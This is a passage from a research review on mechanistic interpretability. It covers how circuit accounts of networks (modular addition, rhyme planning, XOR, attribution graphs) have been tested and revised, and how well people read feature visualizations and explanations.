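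The scoring formula shows why several frequencies are needed. At frequency 15, an answer that is wrong by 4 still gets a clock score of 0.99, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 7 (an illustrative choice), the same wrong answer gets −0.99, while the right one still gets 1. Adding the two scores gives almost 0 for the wrong answer and 2 for the right one.

Neurons from a clock network showed the same pattern. The distinction between clocks and pizzas is still valid, since the two respond differently when a and b are far apart. They combine the two numbers differently but use several frequencies in the same way to narrow down the answer. This fits Williams and colleagues' argument that a network need not have one true decomposition.

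#### Testing rival accounts by proof

A similar dispute arose over permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Given two permutations of five items, a network can learn to predict the result of applying one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the trigonometric account to this task, proposing that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined the same kind of network and gave a different account, based on cosets. One example of a coset is the set of all permutations that put a particular item in a particular place.

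Each side had experimental evidence, so Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They turned an account into a mathematical proof that the network gets at least a certain share of answers right. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations of five items would also prove this, but it requires no understanding of how the network works. A good account should allow a shorter proof because it identifies regularities that cover many inputs at once. If the account is wrong or leaves too much of the network unexplained, a proof based on it can guarantee very little accuracy.

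Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier accounts, so they developed a third that drew on both. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and less for the rest. Computing the guarantee took about a third of the time needed to run every pair through the network.

Both earlier accounts may have described real regularities but too few of them, so the failed proofs do not show that either account was false. Attempting a proof reveals gaps that a steering experiment can miss, because a proof has to account for the behaviour of every part of the network that could change the answer. So far, such proofs have been practical only for tiny networks.

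### Do models plan their rhymes?

In the "rabbit" couplet, steering changed the rhyme only when applied at the line break, which suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses candidate rhymes there. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Several groups have since looked for planning in other models.

Nainani and colleagues tried a similar couplet on Gemma-2-2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). They counted something as planning only if the model represented a later word in advance and that representation influenced the words in between. None of the six tokens leading up to the rhyme "habit" met both conditions. The circuit for "habit" included features that respond to the sounds of words. Suppressing the "habit" features did not change the words before the rhyme, although it had in Haiku.

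Hanna and Ameisen found a more gradual process in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They studied up to 100 couplets per model, including this one from the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3:

*Fury burns where calm once stayed,*
*Hope flickers where the shadows laid*

The larger models began the second line with little planning. Late in the line, features that represent nearing the end of a line became active, and rhyme features then stayed active until the model wrote a rhyming word. This is closer to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues originally expected to find in Haiku.

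Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?* (2026). They steered models at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme and found evidence of planning even in the smallest models they tested, though it was weaker there. They measured planning by degree, using measures such as how early in the second line the intervention took effect, how much it changed the model's choice of words, and how well it promoted words that led up to the new rhyme. A model can show a little planning on these measures and still fail the yes-or-no test that Nainani and colleagues used, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning.

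*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes instead of steering. The researchers trained one probe to detect the coming rhyme at the line break and others to detect it at later positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the couplets, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. If the model prepares the rhyme at the line break, the first probe should do clearly better than those just after it. There was no reliable difference in Qwen3 or Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but there was one in the largest model of each family. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so this is evidence of preparation but not proof that the preparation affects the line.

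The closest repetition of the original experiment is *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which used cross-layer transcoders on small open models. Its steering tests covered 444 word pairs and 8,640 generated lines in seven experimental settings. It found no features for planned words at the line break. Steering there almost completely determined the next token, but the effect disappeared before the end of the line and did not change the rhyme.

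One part of the Haiku result did carry over to the small models. In all 247 pairs where steering had a detectable effect, the effect was concentrated at a single position. However, steering in directions unrelated to the rhyme also worked best at that position. An effect at only one position is therefore weaker evidence of a plan than it first appears, unless researchers also steer with unrelated features for comparison. The Haiku evidence is stronger in another respect, because steering worked at the line break, a whole line before the rhyme, while in the small models it worked close to the word it changed.

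*Planning or Improvisation?* considers three explanations for the difference. The small models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it. Planning may appear only in larger models, and the paper estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models it tested. Or the small models may plan in a form that transcoder features don't capture. Maar and colleagues give some support to the last explanation, because their steering affected small models without relying on transcoder features.

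The later results don't show that the Haiku account is wrong, but they suggest that model size matters. The account only ever described some poems by one model. A reader who saw only the "rabbit" diagram and concluded that "language models plan their rhymes" would have overgeneralized.

### What exposed the problems, and did published data help?

| Account | What led to the revision | Status |
|---|---|---|
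| Car spread over dog neurons | Better tools for viewing neurons and following the signal | Probably wrong |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | Ordinary text and sentences of other kinds | Incomplete |
| Comparing years | A different unit of analysis | Unsettled |
| Clock algorithm | A rival hypothesis and other network designs | True of some networks |
| Planned rhymes | Tests on other models | Supported in Haiku, disputed in small models |

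These revisions all came from new experiments, not from rereading published features or activating examples. For the car circuit, the published images caused the error, and anyone who looked at them without the account would also have seen dogs. The new experiments were possible because the networks were available. Anyone can download GPT-2 or InceptionV1, and anyone with a computer can train a network to do modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* re-examined the same pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had studied, so differences in training could not explain the different account.

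Haiku is the exception because Anthropic published interactive graphs for its poems but not the model's weights. Outsiders can use the graphs to check whether Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features sensibly, but they can't steer Haiku with unrelated features at the line break or try a thousand more couplets. They had to test other models instead, and finding no planning in those models barely weakens the original claim.

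Specific accounts also made the errors easier to find. Researchers could check the claim that a later layer recovers the car by following particular connections, and the clock formula implied that the distance between two numbers should not matter. A gallery of neurons with pictures of dogs would not have given anyone a reason to look for a neuron that reads the combination. Cammarata still took six years to withdraw the car account, and he writes that by then it had helped convince much of the field that neurons were too tangled to study directly.

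## Can a circuit account pass its tests and still be wrong?

Several accounts that researchers later revised had first passed careful experiments. Most such experiments test whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a task. It is necessary if the model does worse without it, and sufficient if it can still do the task after researchers switch off or replace the rest of the model. Neither test checks the written description of what the circuit does, so a circuit can pass both even if that description is false.

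### What necessity and sufficiency leave open

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure sufficiency with the score

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) ÷ (m_model − m_empty)

m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than a particular wrong one, and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3.5 for the circuit, then f is 0.875.

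The score can go above 1. GPT-2's negative name mover heads make the right name less likely, so a circuit that omits them might have a margin of 5 and a score of 1.25. Mueller and colleagues therefore summarize f over a range of circuit sizes in two ways. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards higher scores. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which counts the missing heads as an error. Components that hurt the answer are also part of the mechanism, so an account of how the model works should do well on the second measure.

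Testing whether a part is necessary can mislead in two ways. The test can miss a part that matters. GPT-2's name movers contribute heavily to its choice of name, yet the model gives nearly the same answer without them. The test can also pick out a part that is necessary for the task only because it is necessary for everything. A computer can't add numbers without its power cable, but the cable doesn't explain how it adds.

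### Do circuits recur, and do they belong to one task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent: mostly the same parts should recur across examples of a task. It should also be specific: the task should depend on it more than on the circuits for other tasks. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, sentences like the one about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

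For each of 1,000 examples per task, an algorithm ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit S contains the parts that appear in at least half of these per-example circuits Cᵢ. Li and Subramani then calculated

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| ÷ |Cᵢ|

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without S) ÷ normal accuracy

specificity gap = drop in accuracy without the task's own circuit − average drop without the other tasks' circuits

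The random set has the same size and mix of parts as the circuit but comes from outside it. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of answers right, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit. The necessity is then 0.5. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 55 points, so if removing the other circuits lowers it by an average of 54, the specificity gap is 1 point.

They built circuits from two kinds of parts, components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and individual neurons, and ranked the parts with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both methods estimate how the answer would change if an activation took the value it has on a slightly altered prompt, but they trace the effect back through the model differently. In the table, reuse is a median over models and tasks, and the other figures are averages.

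| Parts | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The component circuits found with EAP-IG pass the necessity test and recur reliably, but removing a different task's circuit damages performance almost as much. The neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but they cover only about 4% of what matters on a typical example. An account of "the addition circuit" could therefore describe parts that the model also uses for other tasks, or neurons that play little part in most sums.

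The choice of method also affects which circuit researchers find. Li and Subramani compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared parts divided by the number of different parts in the two circuits together. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition shares an average of 26 components with another task's circuit, while 31 appear only in the addition circuit and 32 only in the other:

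J = 26 ÷ (26 + 31 + 32) ≈ 0.29

Across all models, circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, while circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. At 0.23, two circuits of 50 components each would share about 19. RelP's component circuits were hardly more necessary than random sets, so the disagreement may partly reflect a weaker method. But a reader who sees only one circuit diagram cannot tell how different it would look with another method.

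Some of these results follow from the sizes involved. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, a 10% circuit has 24 components, and EAP-IG chose MLP blocks for nearly all of them. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so the circuits had to overlap heavily. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also close to zero in Llama-3.2-3B, where the circuits overlapped much less.

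Li and Subramani also examined the 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads that all six circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B. One of the heads puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition prompts, 47% on the true-or-false values in logic prompts and 47% on the names in Mary-and-John sentences. A researcher who studied it only on the Mary-and-John sentences might well call it a "name" head and then confirm that it is necessary for the task.

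Sparse autoencoder features did not solve the problem. On Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and a tenth of the size, but their average reuse was only 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and over 90% for components. On the Mary-and-John task, removing the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary by example.

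They also suggest a more favourable reading, that models may reuse general machinery because it helps them generalise. In that case the shared parts are worth explaining, but not as the mechanism of one task. The results held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. They have not tested larger models or tasks with several steps, where the pattern might differ.

### Several accounts of one network

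Even a circuit that is necessary, sufficient and specific can have more than one explanation. Suppose a network computes XOR, which means it detects whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its last hidden layer has two neurons, P and Q, and its output is P − Q.

| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

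One researcher counts P as "on" whenever it is above 0.5. P then detects that at least one input is 1, Q detects that both are, and the output is on when P is on and Q is off. Another researcher sets the threshold at 1.5. P then detects that exactly one input is 1, and the output follows P. Both accounts are correct for every input, but they differ on where the network computes whether exactly one input is 1.

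Interventions don't settle which account is right. If the researchers switch off Q when both inputs are 1, the "at least one" account predicts that the output turns on, and the "exactly one" account predicts that it stays off. The output becomes 1, halfway between its usual values. If they instead raise P to 2 and leave Q unchanged, the two predictions are reversed, and the output is again 1. Whether the researchers count 1 as on or off, each account predicts one experiment correctly and the other incorrectly.

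Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests similarly single out one circuit account. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, then tested every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of 536 interpretations each, and 45,543 in total, in which every neuron consistently stood for a logical operation.

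They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might carry them out. To test a match, they copied an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 places, so a researcher who had thought of only one would have had perfect experimental support for it.

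Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible accounts, so many of the thousands differ less than the total suggests. Still, the median number of accounts rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in those with five. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

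Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of rival accounts, at least up to four functions. Language models learn far more tasks, so they may allow fewer rival accounts than these toy networks. Nobody can check this by listing every circuit in a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale needs to show why it would.

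They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an account only has to predict and control behaviour. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The reply is a good one if the rival accounts agree wherever anyone will use them. It is less reassuring to an auditor, because two accounts that agree on every tested prompt may disagree about an untested one.

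### Interventions that cannot fail

Tests of attribution graphs can also just repeat the calculation that produced the graph. Suppose feature A has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to feature B, so the graph shows an edge of 2. If researchers freeze the attention patterns and steer A to −4, B's input falls by 0.5 × 8 = 4. This doesn't confirm the edge, because the fall comes from the same multiplication that produced it.

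Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching, which makes such results common. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding its effect at each one while the model runs could count the effect twice. To avoid this, they calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer. If B reads from that layer, its response automatically matches the graph. The experiment can therefore test only the later steps, where B is supposed to excite feature C, and C to make a word more likely, because the original model computes those steps itself.

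A circuit account can pass its tests and still be wrong if the replacement model is mechanistically unfaithful, meaning that it produces the right activations through a different computation from the original model's. If the original multiplies 2 by 2 and the replacement adds 2 and 2, both give 4. If one of the numbers is changed to 3, the original gives 6 and the replacement gives 5.

Ameisen and colleagues give a possible case from an analogy prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other through the layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into its first layer, and the mutual reinforcement disappears from the graph. If the original model does use that reinforcement, the simpler graph is unfaithful,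 however well the transcoder reconstructs the activations.

Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Some of that agreement may be guaranteed. The same change to an 18-layer research model and its replacement had effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew over later layers, so a long chain of arrows deserves less trust than a short one.

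It is easy to read too much into one successful intervention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98. One explanation is that the model then adds 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But by the same explanation, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

### From one prompt to an algorithm

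A trace can be accurate for its prompt and still leave out the rule the model follows. Ameisen and colleagues had Haiku continue a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph correctly shows "Sally" features promoting the answer "Sally". The model probably looks for an earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it, but the graph cannot show this because it takes the attention patterns as given. A reader would therefore not learn what the model would do with "Uncle Bob".

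Features can also be too narrow to support a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". Each graph might contain a feature that someone would label "say *during*", but no single feature was active on all twelve prompts. An account of one prompt would make its feature sound general, even though the feature covers only some of the contexts where the model says "during".

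Combining many prompts does not automatically solve this. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average each connection's score over all the examples and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles every example the same way. Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions through a middle step and the other half from memory. A connection on either path that scores 10 on one half and 0 on the other averages 5, so the method returns one circuit containing both paths, even though the model used only one of them for each answer.

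Real circuits seem to vary in this way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites Franco and colleagues, who found that the circuits for individual Mary-and-John prompts fall into families. It also cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the published circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs.

Some evidence suggests that circuits for different prompts share a common core. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models form the representations that simple classifiers use to detect concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The graphs for 100 prompts differed in their details, but the features that best predicted the classifier's result appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A tool could report how often each part of a diagram recurs, so that readers can separate the core from details specific to one prompt. Recurrence alone doesn't show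 that a feature drives the output, though, since the features that recurred in Li and Subramani's Mary-and-John circuits did not determine which name the model produced.

An algorithm that holds across prompts may be specific to one model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models on the Mary-and-John task. Name movers matter most in GPT-2 small, heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia 1B, and heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in OLMo 1B. The paper also distinguishes heads that support the answer from heads that only show the expected attention pattern. Labeling a head by its attention pattern alone can therefore give it a role it does not play.

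Addition is the best case for inferring an algorithm from a trace, because researchers can try every input, which they can't do for refusals or deception. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the feature connections that stay the same across prompts. The features for adding particular digits connected to the features for matching answers, as the graph of 36 + 59 had suggested. Using the full set of sums, they also found mistakes in their labels. They had taken one feature to mean "the answer ends in 5", but it responded only to a 6 plus a 9.

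### Making the tests harder to pass

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes in advance, so they could not regroup features to fit the results. But they typically tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they chose the steering strength partly by trial and error. Fixing the layer and strength in advance, or reporting the results for every layer and strength tried, would make a confirmation more convincing.

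Checking whether an intervention changes the original model's output is a stronger test, because constrained patching does not guarantee such a change. A test in the replacement model would agree with the graph by definition. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also ablates features in the original model. The swap from Texas to California meets this standard because it changed the original model's output.

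Šekrst and Geld accept the swap as the best available kind of test but point out that the features still belong to the transcoder. The experiment shows that pushing the model in the "California" direction has the predicted effect, but not that the model normally uses that direction as a single unit. Arora and colleagues' neuron account of the same question helps because it did not rely on a transcoder.

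Another weakness is that researchers usually design the tests for their own circuits. MIB instead compares methods on the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, using the same altered prompts for everyone. How the prompts are altered partly defines the task. For example, replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to a stranger's, not whether it can choose between the two people in the sentence. Final scores come from a private test set, which for the Mary-and-John task contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

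Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the Mary-and-John task using a circuit they had specified, so they can check directly whether a method finds the right connections. In the models without a known circuit, the best methods were those that estimate each connection's effect or learn which connections to keep. In a separate test of locating particular concepts in a model's activations, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's ordinary dimensions.

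These scores measure how well a method finds a circuit's parts, so a circuit would get the same score whether its description was true or false. They are also averages, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) stresses that any such score depends on the population of tests researchers chose. An account that is right on every ordinary prompt and wrong on every unusual one would score 90% if a tenth of the test prompts were unusual, and 100% if none were.

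## How well do people read output that comes without an account?

A circuit account can pass its tests and still be wrong, so a tool might show people only examples and scores instead. People then have to work out for themselves what the output means. Researchers have tested how well they do this, mostly with image networks.

### Which picture activates the neuron?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict what activates a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN). A neuron here is one detector that the network applies across the whole picture. Participants saw nine pictures that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right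 half the time. The reference pictures were either photographs or feature visualizations, the synthetic images that had made some of InceptionV1's neurons look like dog detectors.

The ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference pictures, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline, but people also answered faster and more confidently with them. Experts did no better than lay people. Neurons picked for their clear visualizations were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

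The task was easy by design. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range, so a vague idea of what it detects was often enough to choose correctly. When Borowski and colleagues looked through the harder neurons, they were often surprised that people had chosen the right photograph and couldn't explain how they had done it.

The group next tested whether people understood what causes a neuron to activate. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activate a neuron and made two copies of each. A plain square covered the part that mattered most to the neuron's activation in one copy and the part that mattered least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more.

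The 323 crowd workers were in five groups, each with a different kind of reference picture or none. Their accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images, about the same with photographs, and 60% with no reference pictures. More than half of their advantage over guessing therefore came from what they already knew about photographs, and the reference pictures added only about seven points. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored about 63%.

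Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the easier task with more than 1,900 people and 767 neurons from nine networks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time, and newer and larger networks were no easier to read than InceptionV1. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the test slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones near the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation. The reference images stayed as extreme as before. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic images.

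People who study a neuron's strongest examples therefore learn to recognise little beyond its strongest cases. Paulo and colleagues found the same weakness in labels that a language model wrote from such examples, so people do not avoid it by reading the examples themselves.

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They tested single neurons from older networks, and in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) have since found that people could use the weakly activating pictures in the two-choice task to rule out the wrong answer without knowing what the neuron detects. When they replaced the strongly activating reference pictures with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about it, people were still right 60% of the time on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had the higher original score,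 83% compared with 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its new baseline, by about 27 points compared with 23.

### Pointing, naming and predicting

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination, and used them on sparse autoencoder features from six image networks. Participants saw a feature's synthetic image and nine photographs that activated it, each with a heatmap of where the feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 people.

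To score a click, let p be the share of the photograph that is less active than the spot clicked, and q the share that is less active than the photograph's average. Then

score = 0.5 · p ÷ q, if p is less than q

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − q) ÷ (1 − q), otherwise

Suppose 70% of a photograph has below-average activity. A click on a spot more active than 91% of the photograph scores 0.85, and a click on a spot of average activity scores 0.5. Fixing the average at 0.5 allows comparison between features confined to a small area and features spread over the whole scene.

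The table shows click scores multiplied by 100. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, where 1 means identical.

| Network | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 80 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 80 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

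People usually clicked in roughly the right area. But they were most confident about DINOv2's features, where they clicked least accurately and agreed least about what they saw. Average confidence varied by only 0.3 points across six networks, so this is weak evidence that confidence misleads, but it doesn't support the idea that people can tell when they have understood a feature. Agreement doesn't prove understanding either, since everyone who looked at InceptionV1's synthetic images would have agreed that they saw dogs.

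In a smaller study from September 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues had the same people name a feature and then predict its activity. The study used two autoencoder features from a network that had processed photographs of birds. The researchers divided each photograph into 16 squares and marked the feature's activity in each square as low, medium or high. Participants studied five of these marked photographs, wrote down what they thought the feature detected, then marked the squares of ten new photographs themselves.

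Most people correctly identified the features as branches and water, but their predictions were less accurate. The predictions' correlation with the true activity averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be a perfect match. A language model that read only captions of the squares reached 0.66 and 0.88.

A correct name for a feature can leave out details that people need to predict its response. The label "water" does not distinguish calm lakes from choppy ones, but one participant noticed that the feature responded more strongly to pronounced waves. Seven people correctly marked all or nearly all of the new photographs that did not activate the feature, and they had generally written more detailed descriptions than the others.

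The results probably overstate how well people read the output. Chiaburu and colleagues excluded five of their 21 participants for missing or very vague explanations of both features. That suited their purpose of validating an automatic score, but it removed the people who had failed to read the output. Both features were also unusually easy to name, yet participants spent an average of 25 minutes on the pair. At that pace, one person would need about 2,560 hours to go through all 12,288 features in the dictionary.

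### Rating the features of language models

Researchers studying language models have more often rated features themselves than tested whether people could predict them. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one of the researchers looked at text that activated a neuron or feature in a one-layer model and guessed what it did. Each guess was scored out of 14, with more confident readings scoring higher. The median neuron scored 0, the lowest possible score.

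About eight months later, Templeton and colleagues inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features from Claude 3 Sonnet. They judged the neurons significantly less interpretable, because a typical neuron was active in several unrelated contexts. They reported no human scores and used Claude 3 Opus for the numerical comparison.

The people who rated these features had also helped to develop the method that produced them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a blinded design that guards against favouritism. Five people rated 150 features from one model and seven rated 192 from another, in random order and without knowing which of two kinds of autoencoder each feature came from. They judged whether each feature's behaviour had an explanation, especially on its strongest examples.

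Even a blinded rater can answer "yes" with a wrong explanation in mind. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, by contrast, a reader's answer can be wrong, and the two researchers' answers often were.

A low rating is also hard to interpret. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in a 2026 model have one main job, which is very different from a median rating of 0. Some of the difference must come from the models, since a one-layer network is very simple. But the display matters too, because Cammarata's own tool had made his Titanic neuron look less coherent than it was. A score of 0 shows that one person could not make sense of a neuron with the display available, not that the neuron has no clear function.

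### What do readers do when the output makes no sense?

People in these experiments knew they were guessing, and in most of the experiments someone checked their answers. At work, a person can misread a chart for years without finding out.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists, whose job includes building and checking predictive models, use two interpretability tools. One charts SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its input variables. The other builds a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable, and plots the curves. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more.

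The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and many misused them because they misunderstood what the tools were for. Unfaithful output can't fully explain these mistakes, because an additive model is made up of its curves, and a chart of those curves can hardly misrepresent it. The study did not compare the charts with written accounts, so it can't show whether an account would have prevented the mistakes.

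Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, looked more closely at how people come up with their own explanations when none is given. They trained a simple classifier to separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones by adding up a weight for each word in a review. "Chicago" was among the words that counted most towards "fake", although all the reviews were of Chicago hotels.

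Eight people judged whether reviews were genuine, with the classifier's verdict shown and the predictive words highlighted, and were interviewed afterwards. All eight found the highlights confusing. One said, "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". They tried to work out the reason, and their explanations differed. When they couldn't, they either ignored the highlights or settled on explanations that had no basis in how the classifier worked.

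The highlights accurately showed which words the classifier used, but not why "Chicago" had the weight it did. The classifier contains only a number for the word, so someone could inspect every part of it without finding the reason. Qu and colleagues think that people who write fake reviews like to mention the hotel's full name and its city. In reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles, city names were again among the strongest signs of a fake.

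In another part of the study, each highlighted word came with a short explanation of this kind, written by a language model. All eight participants then began to think about patterns in the writing instead of single words. Seven accepted some of the explanations and rejected others, usually according to their own ideas about fake reviews. The group was small and came from the researchers' own institution, and one researcher analysed the interviews. But in an earlier experiment with 220 people, those who had seen explanations were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without the classifier's help than those who had seen only the words.

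Explanations that sound plausible can also do harm. Qu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify the 1,600 Chicago reviews using different sets of hints that the model had written.

| Source of the hints | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No hints | 67% |
| The classifier's predictive words | 70% |
| 60 sample reviews | 63% |
| General knowledge | 60% |

Hints based on the classifier's words helped a little, while the other two sets were worse than no hints. The classifier's words had an advantage, because the classifier had learned them from the same 1,600 reviews. The reader was also a language model, so people may react differently. Still, someone who browses a few dozen examples and forms a theory is in much the same position as Haiku with its 60 reviews.

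### When are examples enough?

How well people read raw output depends heavily on how many examples a tool shows and which ones. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw a single strongly activating photograph were right 73% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Some of that gain probably came from elimination, the shortcut that Colin and colleagues later exposed. But ruling out wrong readings is also useful in practice, and showing only the strongest examples makes it harder.

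Some features are also easier to read than others. In Colin and colleagues' study, networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to read, both when people pointed and when they described. Borowski and colleagues noticed that easy neurons tended to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while the examples for difficult neurons had little in common. A few examples are enough for a feature as simple as the one for "Stark".

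The 99th-percentile test showed that examples are a poor basis for predicting moderate activations. Examples also do not explain why a feature matters. People who need to know either will tend to supply their own answer, and the evidence on confidence suggests that they may not notice when it is wrong.

People in these experiments looked at one neuron, feature or highlighted word at a time, often in easy cases, and never had to work out a circuit. Someone who opens an unlabelled attribution graph has to make the same kind of guess for dozens of features, then decide how they fit together. A wrong guess about one feature can make a wrong guess about the next seem more plausible. Nothing in the graph will correct either mistake unless the reader writes the guesses down and tests them.

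## Do narrative explanations improve people's judgement?

People who read bare output tend to make up their own explanation of it, often a wrong one. A written explanation might prevent that, or it might pass on the writer's mistakes. No published experiment appears to have compared readers given a written account of a circuit with readers given the raw features. The nearest evidence comes from explainable AI, a neighbouring field that mostly explains single predictions, such as why a model rejected a loan application.

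Researchers in that field measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- Preference is whether people like an explanation or find it convincing.
- Understanding is whether they can answer questions about the model correctly, although some studies only ask people whether they feel they understand it.
- Reliance is how often they follow the model's prediction. Following it when it is wrong is called overreliance.
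- Accuracy is how often their own final decision is right.

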